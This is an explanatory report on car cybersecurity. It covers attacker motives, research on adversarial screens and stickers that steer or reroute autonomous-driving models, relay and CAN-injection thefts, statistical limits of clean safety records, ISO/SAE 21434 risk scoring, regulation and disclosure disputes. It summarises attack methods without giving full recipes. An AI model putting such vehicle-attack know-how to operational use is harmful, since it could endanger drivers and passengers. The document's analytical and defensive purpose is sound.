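The remaining advantage is the ability to reach many cars, which mostly applies to computer break-ins. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, and an attacker would have to walk about as far to put stickers across a city as to knock down its signs. A flaw in a carmaker's servers can expose a whole fleet, as happened with the two carmakers described in Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. Both have since fixed the problem.

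### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Aim | Budget | Method most likely to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | The car or what is in it | Thousands of dollars, if one device opens many cars | Imitating the key |
| Prankster | Amusement or attention | Some spare time | Blocking a robotaxi, or booking many at once |
| Protester | Publicity, or fewer such cars on the street | Little money but many people | Blocking or damaging cars in public |
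| Extortionist | Payment from a company | Enough for skilled staff and bought tools | Locking the company's computers, or threatening its fleet |
| State | Harming or following one person, or disrupting a rival | Very large, over years | A break-in through servers or suppliers; perhaps a tailored false scene |

Nearly all the attacks that make a car swerve or brake are useless to thieves, who want the car intact. Protesters want people to know why they acted, so they gain little from an attack that looks like an accident.

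An extortionist needs an attack that can be repeated and that can be called off if the victim pays. Stickers work poorly because the company can remove them. A remote flaw that disables a fleet would work much better, but criminals can also make money without attacking cars. In June 2024, for example, ransomware shut down the systems of CDK Global, whose software is used by thousands of North American car dealerships.

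States are the most plausible users of an elaborate false scene, because they may greatly value a death that looks like a software error. But they also have older ways to kill someone that depend much less on the weather.

Pranksters would be the main concern if a pattern that works on common cars became public, because copying it would take only a few sheets of paper.

### Taking the passenger somewhere else

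Most research on false scenes assumes that the attacker wants a crash. In *Beyond Crash* (February 2026), the attacker instead wants the car to arrive safely at a place the attacker has chosen. The paper suggests three targets: a robotaxi passenger who does not know the city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a vehicle carrying someone politically important. Diverting the car makes more sense for a robber or kidnapper than a crash, which might kill the passenger, destroy the goods and bring the police.

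In simulation, driving ahead of the victim with a screen worked equally well against two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP. An attempt counted as a success if the victim came within about six metres of the chosen place before time ran out. Across both agents, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction, but in 20 of 26 on longer routes with three. A real abduction across a city might involve many more junctions.

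Weather and light also limited the attack. In a separate test of 14 combinations of the two on one route, the victim failed to follow the whole route in three. Two of these had heavy rain, and in the third a low sun changed the colours on the screen.

The paper's main threat model assumes that the attacker has the victim's model or a similar one, and the paper suggests that an attacker who knows the car's make could get the model's internal values. That seems optimistic for a commercial robotaxi, since outsiders cannot buy one. The team also tested patterns on models they had not been designed for, and the victim followed the whole false route in six of eight cases. However, these models were variants of TCP with the same type of image-processing network, so they were much more alike than two companies' products would be.

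In the physical experiment, a small model car with instructions to go straight followed another model car indoors. The car in front carried a phone that displayed the patterns. A "left" pattern turned the following car's wheels by 20.5 degrees on average, and a "right" pattern turned them by up to 13.1 degrees. This shows that a pattern on a real screen can affect steering through a real camera, but the experiment did not test rerouting, so it does not show that a full-size car would leave its route.

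Nobody tested whether a passenger would notice the hijacking. The paper measured stealth by how smoothly the car drove and whether it obeyed traffic rules. The hijacked car missed a required second stop at two of five stop signs. A passenger might notice the wrong route on the car's map screen, and a robotaxi company could see that its car had left the planned route.

A robber also has simpler options than rerouting a car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described vandals attacking a Waymo and leaving the passenger inside helpless. They put that person in danger without controlling the car's route. Rerouting would let a robber choose a quiet place and reach the passenger before they had called for help. That might be worth the effort for a cash shipment, but hardly for an ordinary passenger's phone.

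### What attackers have done so far

Thieves have the longest record of attacking cars' electronics. In a relay theft, two radio devices pass signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house, so the car behaves as if the key were beside it. In November 2017, West Midlands Police in England released footage of two men stealing a Mercedes this way from a driveway. The British government said in February 2025 that thieves used electronic devices in about 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales.

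When carmakers improved their keys, some thieves began attacking the CAN bus instead. In July 2022, thieves in London stole a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car security researcher. Tabor and Ken Tindell, a specialist in CAN networks, worked out how the thieves did it, and Tindell published the explanation in April 2023. The thieves had connected a device to wiring they could reach from outside the car, and the device sent a forged message that a valid key was present. Criminals were selling such devices for thousands of euros.

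Thefts by CAN injection are the best evidence against dismissing laboratory attacks as too technical for criminals. CAN injection requires somebody to study a car's messages and build special hardware, much as the researchers did in 2010. Criminals did that work because a stolen car is worth far more than the device. Researchers also keep finding new flaws that criminals could use. DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reports one that affects models from Honda, Toyota and Jeep. The two million figure counts vulnerable cars, not thefts.

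In early 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, who held a grudge, used a colleague's login to remotely keep more than 100 customers' cars from starting and set off their horns. The dealership had installed the devices that made this possible to deal with customers who missed payments. The attacker did not have to find a software flaw. The system could not stop a car that was already moving.

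People who object to robotaxis have used even simpler methods. In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. Waymo called this vandalism. Loosely speaking, a cone is a false input to the car's sensors, and it required no technical development.

Mass bookings can cause disruption without any tampering with the cars. On 1 September 2022, attackers sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, so the weakness was in the booking service, not the driving. In 2025, the programmer Riley Walz got about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco as a prank.

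Most of the other incidents are vandalism. A crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and protesters burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025. Police arrested a man after an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood on 11 July 2026, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). Stumpf reported this December, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, that Denver police think one man has thrown eggs at Waymos about 30 times since the service began there in September. They are not sure they can charge him with a crime. In the earlier sum, q × L is close to zero for him, so he has no reason to prefer a subtle method.

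As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal remotely steering a stranger's moving car or using an adversarial example against a car on a public road. Popular accounts still rely on researchers' work. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026), for example, opens with the 2015 Jeep demonstration. But the public record is too incomplete to rule out such attacks, because police would first have to recognize one, and a false scene may leave little or no trace.

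### How much a clean record proves

Companies often cite their own clean records. In 2019, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by anything in Keen's report. This suggests that criminals weren't using those attacks widely, because Tesla would probably have heard about some of them. The statement is stronger evidence if Tesla observed many opportunities for an attack and would have noticed an attack when it happened.

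For the number of opportunities, statisticians have a quick method called the rule of three. Suppose that an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no events at all is:

(1 − p)^n

The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

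p ≈ 3 / n

If nothing has happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability is about 3/n. The approximation needs a fairly large n. For the three failed runs in each of the rooftop tests, it gives a useless bound of 100%, while the exact formula gives 63%.

Waymo's mileage makes a good example. Stumpf gives it as more than 270 million driverless miles, with another 4 million each week. Suppose that no attack on the software had caused a crash in any of them, and treat each mile as a trial. The upper bound is then:

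3 / 270,000,000 = 1 crash per 90 million miles

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover about 208 million miles a year. Even if they had no such crashes over that distance, the underlying rate could still be as high as 2.3 a year. That is low for a fleet of thousands of cars, and it would be reassuring if the rule's assumptions held.

Past miles without an attack mostly don't limit future risk, because the rule assumes that p stays the same and attackers change what they do. Shortly before thieves began to buy CAN injection devices, a carmaker could probably have pointed to millions of cars with no such thefts and calculated a tiny, badly wrong bound. Most security engineers in the British car industry expect cars to become more vulnerable within three years, according to McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* ("Can hackers take control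 of your car with a cyberattack?"). They may be mistaken, but no number of past miles can refute their opinion.

The clean record also provides very little evidence of how well the cars would resist an attack. If nobody attempted an attack in those 270 million miles, the record is evidence that T has been low, but it contains no trials of F, M or N. A company that uses it to argue that its perception software is robust is treating evidence about T as evidence about another factor.

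The miles are also not independent, because cars with the same software tend to fail together. A million miles on one version may amount to little more than one trial of whether that version has a particular flaw. Suppose the 270 million miles involved 30 substantially different versions (an invented figure), and none turned out to have a flaw attackers could exploit. The rule of three then gives 3/30, so the next version could still have a 10% chance of having such a flaw.

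Finally, the company has to be able to see an attack. If its logs reveal a fraction s of all attacks, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If s is 0.1, the bound in the Waymo example rises tenfold, to one crash per 9 million miles. If s is zero, there is no bound. A break-in may leave altered software or strange messages, but a false scene leaves a log of the car detecting a lane and following it, as it would on a normal day. Saved camera images would help only if somebody checked them for signs of an attack.

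A company can measure s, the share of attacks it would detect, by staging known attacks on its own test cars without telling the people who monitor the fleet, then counting how many they find. If Tesla had published that figure in 2019, along with the number of cars and months it had checked, outsiders could have worked out how much weight to give its statement about customers.

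## How standards and regulators score the risk of an attack

A carmaker has to decide which attacks to defend against before anyone has tried them on its customers. The usual procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment, and the main standard for it is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). The procedure gives each attack a risk score from 1 to 5. Two people can follow it correctly and score the same attack 1 and 5 because they assumed different attackers or different drivers.

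### From an asset to a risk value

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the steps and the standard's example scales. For the lane stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane in 2019, the steps might look like this:

- Asset: the thing that needs protection, here the car's information about where its lane runs.
- Damage scenario: the harm to road users. The car enters the oncoming lane and hits another vehicle.
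- Threat scenario: how the asset fails. Somebody makes the lane information false.
- Attack path: what the attacker does, from finding a pattern that works to sticking it on the road.
- Feasibility: how easy the path is, rated very low, low, medium or high.
- Impact: how bad the damage is for safety, finances, operation and privacy, each rated negligible, moderate, major or severe.
- Risk value: a number from 1 to 5 that combines feasibility and impact.
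- Treatment: the company avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario takes the rating of the easiest path, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains. A company that retains a risk because of an assumption records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can monitor. Tesla's reply that drivers can override the car would be such a claim.

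The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility. The most detailed of its three examples gives points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
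| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find a weakness and to develop and use the attack. It is the only factor that can lower the rating by itself, since no other factor reaches the 14 points needed. Its score jumps from 4 points to 17 once the work takes longer than a month. If an attack requires an expert and specialized equipment, those two factors add up to 10 points. Four weeks of work would then bring the total to 14, which is medium feasibility, while five weeks would bring it to 27, which is very low.

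The analyst then looks up the risk value in a matrix, such as the standard's example below. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) reproduces the example's middle rows, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes how the values fall from the top right corner.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
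|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Scoring the three Tesla demonstrations

The scores in this example are illustrations and do not come from Keen or Tesla. They cover only safety, and they describe an attacker who starts before Keen has published anything. The assumptions are:

- Time: one to six months for the wiper picture and the lane stickers, and more than six months for the gamepad. Keen did not report how long its work took.
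- Expertise: one expert for the wipers and the stickers, and several for the gamepad.
- Knowledge: public, because Keen was an outside team. Breier and Hou use the same rule for attacks by third parties.
- Window: easy for the stickers, because anyone can walk up to an intersection. It is difficult for the wipers, which need a screen right in front of the windshield, and for the gamepad, because the flaw that Keen documented in that software version requires a connection to the car's internal network.
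- Equipment: specialized, because the attacker needs a test car with an Autopilot computer that they can already control or study.
- Impact: negligible for the wipers. It is moderate for the stickers, because a watchful driver corrects the swerve in time to prevent serious injury, and severe for the gamepad, because the wheel moves without warning.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
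|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper picture | 17 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 37 | Very low | 1 |
| Lane stickers | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low | 1 |
| Gamepad steering | 19 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 41 | Very low | 2 |

On these assumptions, a company could reasonably put all three attacks near the bottom of its list of risks. The next table changes one assumption at a time. With a ready-made tool or pattern, an attack takes only a week and standard equipment. A layman can then copy the picture or the stickers, but the gamepad attack still needs someone proficient.

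| Change | Wiper picture | Lane stickers | Gamepad steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 points, risk 1 | 28 points, risk 1 | 41 points, risk 2 |
| Somebody publishes a tool or pattern | 11 points, risk 1 | 2 points, risk 3 | 14 points, risk 4 |
| The car has no driver | 37 points, risk 1 | 28 points, risk 2 | 41 points, risk 2 |
| A remote flaw opens the whole fleet | Does not apply | Does not apply | 31 points, risk 2 |

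Publication has by far the largest effect. It also makes the wiper attack easy, but that attack's risk value stays at 1 because it hurts nobody. The gamepad attack gets 14 points, the lowest score that still counts as medium feasibility. An analyst who thinks a layman could run the tool would give it 11 points, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

In a driverless car, the impact of the stickers is rated severe, but this raises the risk value by only one point while the attack remains hard to develop. If the pattern is also public, the risk value is 5.

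Access to a whole fleet does not change the feasibility rating in this example. The window of opportunity changes from difficult to unlimited, which takes 10 points off the total, but the remaining 31 points still mean very low feasibility. The factors also don't include the number of cars, so a remote attack on one car gets the same rating as the same attack on a million cars.

Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main flaw, and the scheme can account for such a fix. A published tool doesn't work on an updated car, so an attacker has to find a new flaw and the score rises back to about 41 points. The score stays at 14 for cars without the update.

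### How a laboratory and a company can disagree

A laboratory and a carmaker can correctly calculate different risk values for the lane stickers if they assume different attackers and drivers. Suppose the laboratory assumes that the attacker copies its published pattern and that the driver is looking at a phone. It rates the feasibility as high and the impact as severe, which gives a risk value of 5. The carmaker assumes that the attacker starts from scratch and that the driver is watching the road, and gets a risk value of 1.

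The carmaker's assumption about the attacker is hard to defend once the attack is published. Breier and Hou explain that analysts rate elapsed time against what experts know at the time of the rating, so the carmaker cannot keep giving an attack all 17 points for development time after the development is public. It could reasonably keep some of them if the publication omits the exact pattern, or if its newer software no longer follows the stickers, which it can test.

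The risk value is 3 if the pattern is public and the driver is watchful. The remaining disagreement is about the driver, and better data on how drivers respond to a sudden swerve would help settle it.

Some of the confusion comes from using one score for both the attacker who discovers an attack and the attacker who repeats it. Smart card evaluators score the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, but a laboratory or company could still publish both totals. For the stickers, the totals would be 28 for discovering the attack and 2 for repeating it.

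The standard's two simpler methods leave less to judgement, but they can give strange results. One considers only the route of the attack: network access means high feasibility, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. The other multiplies four numbers from a common scoring system for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack route, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for whether a user has to do something. Feasibility is rated very low if E is 1.05 or less. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating. Reading a key shared by a whole fleet through an open service port scores no higher than extracting a key from a well-tested secure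 chip.

Neither method makes clear how to classify a sticker attack, because the attacker touches the road but not the car. An analyst who counts this as physical access rates its feasibility very low, while one who counts it as adjacent access, since the attacker only has to reach a place the car will pass, rates it medium. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 2 with the first rating and 4 with the second.

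### How consistent the ratings are

Practitioners have complained about inconsistent ratings. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who reported from within the industry that the points method often produces unrealistic results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. For machine-learning models in automated driving, Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

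Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks a software update, and the result varied widely with the attacker's circumstances. The first person to develop the attack gets 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Someone who repeats it on their own car gets 11 (high), and a workshop employee gets 15 (medium). A stranger who has to remove the control unit from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed gets 21 (low). If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 across these cases.

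These differences are calculated, and analysts who agree on the attacker beforehand might differ much less. There seems to be no published experiment in which many experts independently rated the same attack on a car. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving twenty analysts the same description of the lane stickers, naming the attacker for only half of them, and comparing how widely scores vary within each group.

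### Motive, scale and easier attacks

UL, a testing company, writes that ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out the intruder and their possible motivation and covers only whether an attack is technically possible. The method therefore omits T from the chain of conditions. This omission has some merit, because motives are hard to measure and can change quickly, as they did when thieves took up CAN injection. But the risk value is then not a probability of harm. A 5 for the stickers would mean that an attack is easy and its result is severe, even if nobody ever wants to carry it out.

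The five factors also omit the attack's success rate. An attack that works on one approach in twenty might get extra points for elapsed time, since the attacker has to keep trying, but the scale does not directly score a result such as the two successes in thirty rooftop tests.

To account for scale, Breier and Hou propose asking whether the result of an attack stays with one car or extends to others, for example because many cars share a key. For attacks whose effects spread and whose impact is major or severe, a company would need test results before it could claim that its hardware resists them. Without those results, it would have to rate the attack as if the hardware offered no special resistance, which can raise the feasibility rating and therefore the risk value. Breier and Hou designed the proposal for attacks on chips, but the same question would be useful for a remote flaw or for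 a pattern that fools every car of one make.

They also turn the argument about easier alternatives into a rule. An attack path is irrelevant if another path can cause at least as much damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. So a sticker that hides a stop sign is irrelevant if knocking the sign down would do the same damage. The rule works less well for an attacker who worries about getting caught, because none of the factors includes that risk.

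### What regulators require

UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment before a new vehicle type can be approved in countries that apply it. The version in force since January 2025, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars, trucks, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one control unit. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test them. It must also keep the assessment current and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

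The regulation does not prescribe a scoring method, but a footnote lists ISO/SAE 21434 as one example of the risk assessment knowledge that approval authorities should have. The manufacturer's scores influence what gets tested, because the authority tests only a sample of the protections and must focus on risks that the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer gives sticker attacks a low score of 1, anyone outside the company is less likely to test its cars against them. The authority may also sample low-rated risks, and it would be sensible to include some whose rating depends on an untested assumption about drivers.

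The United States does not require such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can demand a recall afterwards, as it did with the Jeep. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, but it addresses false scenes unusually directly. In it, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, false lidar signals, blinded cameras and inputs that make machine-learning models detect things that are not there.

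NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes documents on vehicle rules, lists possible chapters on remote assistance, the safety case and advanced testing, among others, but none specifically on cybersecurity. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so the agency could still add one.

China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. These categories suit hacking into a vehicle's systems much better than attacks that use stickers to mislead them. Chinese organizations also reported to a UN working group in May 2026 on a separate standard for vehicle data security, according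 to GlobalAutoRegs.

The largest international change in 2026 concerns driverless vehicles. In June a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

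Countries are also negotiating changes to Regulation 155. Most of the 2026 proposals cover matters such as vehicles that several companies build in stages and the approval of separate components. A British proposal deals with robotaxi operators. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer, not a supplier. An attacker who breaks into the operator's systems might send commands to its cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the minutes from a meeting that ended on 1 July, this proposal needed further work. The summaries of these proposals do not mention road markings, signs or camera images.

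### Where a sticker attack belongs

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on the road is not a cyber threat because it leaves every component intact. The regulation's list of threats weakens that argument because it includes a magnet that makes a gearbox sensor give a wrong reading without breaching any software. The list also includes false satellite navigation messages and interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors".

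A laser aimed at a lidar would fit the entry on interference fairly well. The list has no entry for road markings, signs, camera images or machine learning, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". If a sticker attack had been publicly demonstrated on one of its own cars, a manufacturer would struggle to explain why stickers were not relevant. Still, an authority could insist on a test much more easily if the list had an explicit entry.

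The listed protections are also a poor match. For false messages, the vehicle must verify that each message is authentic, usually with cryptography. SAE's *UN R155* (2023) records that SAE's representative asked the UN group in 2023 to clarify the examples for this entry, and that discussion also concerned messages and cryptographic authentication. A painted line has no cryptographic signature for a car to check, so comparing data from several sources would help more. The regulation mentions this, but in connection with falsified records such as mileage.

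Two safety standards cover problems that nobody causes on purpose, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between them. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failing light detector or a firmware crash. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended function, covers equipment that works as designed but not well enough for the conditions, such as a lidar in fog. A camera that correctly photographs stickers has not malfunctioned, which suggests that ISO 21448 applies. However, ISO states that this standard excludes cybersecurity threats. That will probably not change soon, because ISO has approved a new project with the same exclusion.

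Two teams in the same company can therefore each treat a sticker attack as the other's responsibility, the security team because it sees no breach and the safety team because the attack is deliberate. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, but argues that they also matter for the intended function, because malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment the car has to drive in.

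The review is right about the weakness itself, because lines left over from roadworks can cause the same error without an attacker. A safety team can test for this under ISO 21448 and may find a fix that also works against attacks, such as checking where a lane leads.

Safety engineers normally give less weight to conditions that rarely occur. That makes sense for fog or worn paint, but an attacker can search for a pattern that works and then place it at a busy junction. The single white strip that Jing and colleagues designed would almost never appear there by accident. Someone therefore also has to assess deliberate placement, and the security team has the procedure for it. It would be simplest for the safety team to measure how the car responds to false markings, and for the security team to use those measurements when it scores the risk of an attacker placing them.

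Newer standards on AI might close part of the gap. The 2025 survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* cites the view that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 sufficiently addresses problems specific to AI. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety in road vehicles. A company that relies on it to address sticker attacks should be able to name the requirement that covers deliberate manipulation and show test results.

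In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that UN rules require an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover a model's data, development, testing, changes and monitoring in use. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a way to regulate AI through a company's processes and avoid test procedures for specific products. An auditor could check that a manufacturer has a process for finding weaknesses in its lane detection, but the proposal would not by itself require anyone to test how the car responds to stickers on a test track.

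## How companies and researchers disclose and argue over findings

Manufacturers often learn of attacks from outside researchers. Most of these researchers practise coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately to the company and publishing it after an agreed time. By then the two sides have usually been talking for months, but the public sees only what each chooses to release.

### From a private report to publication

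The researchers first send the company a description of the flaw and enough evidence to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw, works out which products have it, and develops and tests a fix. The two sides then agree on a date. For ordinary software, Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. Cars have taken much longer:

| Case | First private report | Publication | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
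| Jeep Cherokee | October 2014 | July 2015 | 9 months |
| PerfektBlue | May 2024 | July 2025 | 14 months |
| Nissan Leaf | August 2023 | April 2025 | 20 months |
| Megamos key chip | November 2012 | August 2015 | 33 months, most of them under a court order |

A carmaker often has to wait for a supplier before it can fix a flaw. In the PerfektBlue case, the supplier had to fix its Bluetooth code before each carmaker could add the fix to its own system and test it. Mercedes told heise online that the researchers contacted it in November 2024, six months after they had told the supplier. Owners then usually had to accept the update, and some needed a contract to receive it wirelessly.

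More brands also make it harder to find a safe publication date. Suppose that ten carmakers use the same code and that each has a 90% chance of being ready by the agreed day, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are ready is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

When a flaw affects several companies, researchers must either wait for the slowest one to fix it or publish while some cars are still vulnerable. PCA Cyber Security, which found the PerfektBlue flaws, named three brands and said that others were vulnerable too. Leaving the others unnamed gave those companies more time, but their customers could not tell that they needed an update.

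### What bug bounties pay for

Some carmakers pay outsiders to report security flaws. An older copy of Tesla's terms on Bugcrowd, the platform that handles the payments, offers up to $15,000 for a flaw in a vehicle. Bugcrowd's *Program updates for Tesla* lists payments from $100 to $100,000. Synacktiv won $200,000, twice that maximum, and a car for its tyre-sensor attack at a hacking contest.

Tesla's legal promises may matter more to researchers than the money. The company asks researchers to register themselves and their car, and to give it a reasonable time to fix a flaw before they publish. If the flaw affects anything beyond the registered car, they must report it within seven days. In return, Tesla promises not to sue them or ask the police to investigate, and it will try to restore the car's software if the research breaks it.

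Attacks on perception probably still don't qualify, because Tesla's terms don't mention cameras, lane detection or machine learning. Bugcrowd adds that Tesla may pay less for an attack that is unreliable or needs unusual conditions, which describes most published attacks on cameras.

Two other American programmes began in 2016. In January, General Motors invited reports but did not pay for them. It promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules. One rule allowed them to publish only after the company had confirmed a fix, so they could never publish a flaw that it chose not to fix. In July, a year after the Jeep recall, Fiat Chrysler started paying $150 to $1,500 per flaw. Its programme initially covered mainly the apps and online services for its Uconnect system, so a report about a fooled camera would not have earned anything. Both companies may have changed their terms since.

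These rules encourage skilled people to look for ways to break in and give them little reason to test perception. A carmaker could offer a separate reward for attacks that make a car perceive a false scene, and state the conditions in advance, such as requiring the attack to work on current software in nine out of ten approaches at 40 km/h on a closed track. The carmaker and the researchers would then settle much of the argument about realistic conditions before the test.

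### What each side gains from its account

Researchers can publish successful attacks more easily than failed ones. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work that tested sign attacks on commercial cars tried each attack only once. With a single trial, an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of recording a perfect success rate.

Security companies also use their findings to sell services. PCA called the PerfektBlue flaws critical. According to heise online, they scored 8.0, 5.7, 5.7 and 3.5 on the common ten-point scale for software flaws, where "critical" starts at 9.0. PCA could fairly argue that several flaws used together are worse than any one of them, but it should then have said that it was rating the combination and explained how.

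Admitting too much can expose carmakers to recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, while a vague denial carries little risk. They also hold the software and driving logs that could settle many disputes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on, but other details in its report were blacked out. Futurism writes that Tesla reportedly asked the US regulator to hide, for every crash documented since 2021, whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was in use.

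A company can have good reasons to withhold such data, including drivers' privacy and a pending lawsuit. Those reasons weaken once the company relies on the same data to tell the public that an attack is harmless.

### An agreement not to name the cars

Disclosure terms can also keep information out of a published study. Under their agreement with the companies, Wang and colleagues did not say which car was which in their rooftop tests of sign recognition. They named five models, four of which they tested, and call this the least concealment that would protect the companies.

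The team told the manufacturer of C2, the only car that the attacks fooled. An owner of one of the five models has no simple way to find out whether the finding applies to their car. With no other information, the chance that it does is one in five. The makers of the other four models also fall under suspicion, although one had no car in the test and the others' cars resisted every attack.

The agreement also makes the result hard to check. Other laboratories cannot repeat the test because they don't know which car C2 is, and nobody outside can test whether a later update fixed the problem. Keeping the names secret makes it harder for a vandal to pick a vulnerable car, and it may have made the companies more willing to talk, but both benefits shrink with time. The parties could agree to withhold the names for a year, or until the company has released a fix, and to give them to a regulator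 from the start.

### Volkswagen and the Megamos chip

In 2013 Volkswagen went to court to stop researchers from publishing work on Megamos Crypto, a chip used in the keys of many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models. An immobilizer in the car lets the engine start only if the chip returns the correct cryptographic response.

Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) write in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* that police had told them of car thefts nobody could explain. They reconstructed the Megamos chip's secret algorithm and found three attacks, all requiring close wireless contact with both the car and the key. A parking attendant or car rental employee might have that access.

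The first attack exploits the design of the cipher. The secret key is 96 bits long, but the cipher's internal state, the working memory that determines its output, has only 56 bits. Searching the possible states instead of the possible keys reduces the number of candidates by a factor of:

2^96 / 2^56 = 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

This was still a lot of computing. The other two attacks needed much less because they exploited careless configuration. One worked on chips whose memory was unlocked or protected only by a publicly known PIN. It took 30 minutes, and the researchers used it to start several cars without the real key. The other relied on predictable secret keys and took a few minutes on a laptop, once the attacker had prepared a large table. Better settings could prevent these two attacks, but preventing the first of the three required a new chip.

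The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the work at the USENIX Security conference. The usual notice in the Netherlands, where two of them worked, was six months, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Volkswagen and other keyless ignitions easy to hack*. But they didn't tell Volkswagen until May 2013, according to *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper* (Cluley, 2015). That left the company only about three months to deal with a problem in keys that drivers already owned.

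Volkswagen asked the researchers to leave out the secret details, and they refused. The company then went to the High Court in London, where the judge added Thales, the French defence company that had developed the algorithm, to the case. On 25 June 2013 the court granted an interim injunction, which applies until a full trial.

Much of the case depended on where the algorithm had come from. The researchers had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a Bulgarian company's software for car keys, which had been on the internet since 2009. English law generally let people take apart a product they had bought to learn how it worked, but that might not help the researchers if the software's makers had obtained the algorithm improperly. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* is inconsistent on this point. It reports that the judge considered the software legitimate, but also that the claimants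 had cast doubt on its legitimacy. The second finding fits the outcome better, because the claimants had to show only that they would probably win at trial to get an interim order.

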